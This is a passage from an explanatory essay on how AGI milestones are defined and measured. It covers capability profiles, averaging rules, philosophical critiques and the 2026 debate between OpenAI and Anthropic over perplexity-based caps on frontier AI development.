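The company makes 15 years of progress in four years, yet no model is much more than eight months ahead of the one before it. Christiano would be right that a slightly worse version comes first, but people would still have little time to react, as Yudkowsky argues.

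Whether the pace will keep doubling is much less certain. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if measurements of the loop implied very fast growth. METR's figures are an early measurement of this kind, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But the figures cover only one company over one year, so they can't show how long the loop will last.

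Outsiders may also see a jump where the developer saw none. If the company in the example released only its first model and its last, the public would see nearly 15 years of progress all at once.

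## How should milestones on the way to AGI be defined?

People who think AGI has already arrived and people who think it is decades away often cite the same evidence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of skill and breadth, a full set of human abilities, or efficiency in learning something new. The evidence was too limited to decide the claim under definitions based on the jobs AI can do. Each kind of definition is based on a different assumption about generality.

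### A single line

A single milestone suits the view that general intelligence has a mechanism threshold, because crossing that threshold would be a real event. If ability comes in degrees, someone has to choose where to put the milestone. OpenAI's charter, for example, puts it at systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Aguilera Briones points out that even a simple milestone such as "better than the average person at cognitive tasks" leaves open which people, which tasks and which conditions it refers to. An AI might draft a contract better than the average adult but worse than the average lawyer, and it might do better than either if it can search the internet.

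Small changes in how a milestone is worded can have large effects on forecasts. In one expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey predates today's models, so the dates are of little use now, but the 69-year gap between such similar milestones is still evidence that wording affects the answers.

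Profit is easier to measure than ability, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A milestone based on job replacement has a similar weakness, because a company may replace a worker with a machine that is worse but much cheaper.

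### A ladder of levels

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI framework replaces the single threshold with five levels of performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an expert one matches the top 10%, and a virtuoso matches the top 1%. The framework rates performance (how well an AI does a task compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow. The framework classified the language models of its day as "Emerging AGI".

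A ladder suits the view that generality comes in degrees, since nobody has to claim that anything special happens between rungs. It still needs a rule for rating systems that do better on some tasks than others. Suppose an AI performs at the expert level on 60% of tasks, competent on 30% and emerging on 10%. It is an expert AGI if the rule requires reaching a level on a majority of tasks, a competent AGI if the rule requires 90%, and only an emerging AGI if the rule requires all of them. DeepMind's researchers described what a suitable set of tests should look like but did not supply one, so the rule remains unsettled.

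Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, sets a lower milestone that he calls "Minimal AGI". An AI reaches it when it can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. Matching exceptional human achievements is a later milestone. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Someone could agree with that forecast and still expect an AI that matches the best human minds to take much longer.

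### A profile of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". They adapt the broad abilities of the CHC model into ten domains and weight each at 10%. The table shows the scores they gave two OpenAI models in each domain, out of ten.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
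| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models got zero for storage because they could not retain what they learned from one session to the next. For retrieval, they got none of the four points for not making things up. The framework describes tasks instead of providing a fixed test, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals.

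The scores are now old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would have different profiles, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in November 2026.

A profile doesn't assume that general intelligence is a single quantity, which makes it more informative than a line or a ladder. But someone has to choose which abilities to include. McGrew's version of the CHC model had 16, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, because they wanted to measure only the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A chatbot with full marks in everything else and none for sensing and movement would score 50% on that measure, but its lack of a body wouldn't lower its score on Hendrycks and colleagues'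 measure.

### How the averaging rule sets the answer

The rule for combining a profile's domains into a single score can matter as much as the AI's abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

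The table applies four rules to three invented systems. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so one very low score lowers it more than it lowers the other two means.

| Rule | Nine domains at 90%, one at 1% | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | All ten at 81% |
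|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| Harmonic mean | 9% | 50% | 81% |
| Every domain must reach 80% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first and last systems are equally close to AGI by the arithmetic mean but far apart by every other rule. The choice of rule can also create or hide a jump. The same improvement in the weakest domain, from 1% to 10%, raises the arithmetic mean by less than one point and the harmonic mean by 41 points.

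Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, responds by using a whole range of rules at once. If *s* stands for the score in each domain, the general formula is

(average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. It gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The coherence-based measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (an earlier version of its total) to 24%.

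These low figures depend heavily on how the formula treats a score of zero. Any zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a minimum score of 1% instead, it would be about 39%. Testing memory could not determine which minimum is right.

Fourati also supposes that a future model's score for memory storage rises from 0% to 30% while nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. That jump would be realistic if poor memory holds back everything else, but misleading if the model could work around it.

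Current models can partly make up for not remembering earlier work, for example by reading an entire project's code or notes at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers therefore need to test whether one ability can make up for another, and could do so by checking which average best predicts how well AI systems do long pieces of real work. Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is a weaker check because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

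### Do human tests suit AI, and would people pass them?

The CHC model is based on differences between people, so it can miss abilities that an AI can lack but in which healthy people hardly differ, such as recognising a chair or remembering what they are in the middle of doing. Hendrycks and colleagues filled some of the gaps, for instance by testing whether an AI can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, but nobody has a complete list of what people can do without effort.

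The same test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards strains a person's memory, whereas a language model can look back at the list in its input. Aguilera Briones notes that a century of testing people can't show that the tests still measure the same abilities when an AI takes them. The evidence so far suggests they may not, since Ilić and Gignac failed to fit four of the CHC model's abilities to language models' scores.

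Most people would fail a strict version of the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% means mastery of all ten domains, well beyond what a college degree requires. Even if the pass mark in each domain were much lower, at the level of the median adult, only one adult in 1,024 would pass all ten if the abilities were unrelated, and one in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5, roughly as mental tests do.

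Henry Molaison, who could not form new lasting memories after surgery, would have scored close to zero for memory storage despite his above-average IQ. A blind lawyer would fail on vision. If AGI requires a pass in every domain, neither would count as generally intelligent by the same standard, though both can plainly reason about unfamiliar problems. Such a demanding standard makes sense for deciding whether one AI could replace a varied group of workers, but it can't also mark the point at which a machine has the general intelligence that every healthy person has.

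### Is there a scale at all?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the search for the right domains and weights can't succeed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They agree that it comes in degrees, but think it does so in a vast number of separate respects because there are so many possible goals and environments. They argue that if one formula puts a system's intelligence at, say, 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different result, so there is no single scale on which a threshold could lie.

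Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to human ability as the standard. It shifts, as it did when people stopped treating chess as a peak of intelligence once machines mastered it. It also favours what humans happen to do well over abilities they lack, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether an AI has general intelligence. An AI could also surpass people at nearly everything without ever having matched them at everything.

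Their argument is strongest against claims about how far away AGI is. It is weaker against claims about progress, because some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no weighting would put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 and a well-educated adult are harder to rank, since each is better at some things. Among models, a single general factor also summarises benchmark scores fairly well.

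*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring models by their generality instead of their intelligence. It defines generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, but adds that the average is not enough. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a model that solves all the easy ones and no hard ones has the same average as a model that solves a scattered half of each, but is much more predictable. Measuring generality avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but the result still depends on which tasks are included.

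The main reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that some decisions need a line even where no natural one exists. In England, the alcohol limit for drivers is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. Drivers don't suddenly change at that level, but the police need a number, and this one is related to the risk of a crash. Laws and contracts that mention AGI need a line for the same reason. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the line also decides when the law or contract takes effect, so the public should know who wrote the definition, who profits from it and who may change it.

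A good milestone has to measure what people care about, and AGI may be too broad for that. Hendrycks and colleagues list more specific milestones that could come before or after AGI, including an AI that can create a pandemic, one that can attack power grids, and one that can do all AI research without people.

### Limits on capability

AI companies are now arguing about where to draw such lines. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved.

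*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued for perplexity as a scale. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The table uses the losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

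| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. The scale's advantages are that it is continuous, it doesn't run out as benchmarks do when models get everything right, and nobody has to define AGI to use it. But it has no mark for human ability, so it can't directly show how far an AI is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

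It is also hard to know in advance where to set a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Only after a model had reached 0.76 did companies learn that this level mattered. The pace is uncertain too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

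Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the data, publishes Anthropic's own curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. His first objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table gives some of his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with each model's score on Anthropic's capability index.

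| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Loss therefore misses most of the advance that came with reasoning models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

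Kaplan's second objection is that companies could move the number without changing what their models can do, for example by altering the training material. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other proposals. Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each measures them on its own code.

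His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

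Kaplan would instead measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that he also wants outside evaluators inside the companies. The second and third measures relate more directly than perplexity to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent.

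Milestones that use several measures again need a rule for combining them. A claim that a system is an AGI should require evidence of competence in every domain, because one serious gap could make the claim false, but a safety limit should apply as soon as any one dangerous ability appears. An AI that could design a pandemic virus would be just as dangerous if it had a poor memory, and averaging its scores over ten domains could hide that danger.

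In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar difficulty in defining which uses of computing power a slowdown should restrict. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They would rather restrict some work that turns out to be harmless than exempt work that speeds up AI progress, and they ignore activities that use little computing power.
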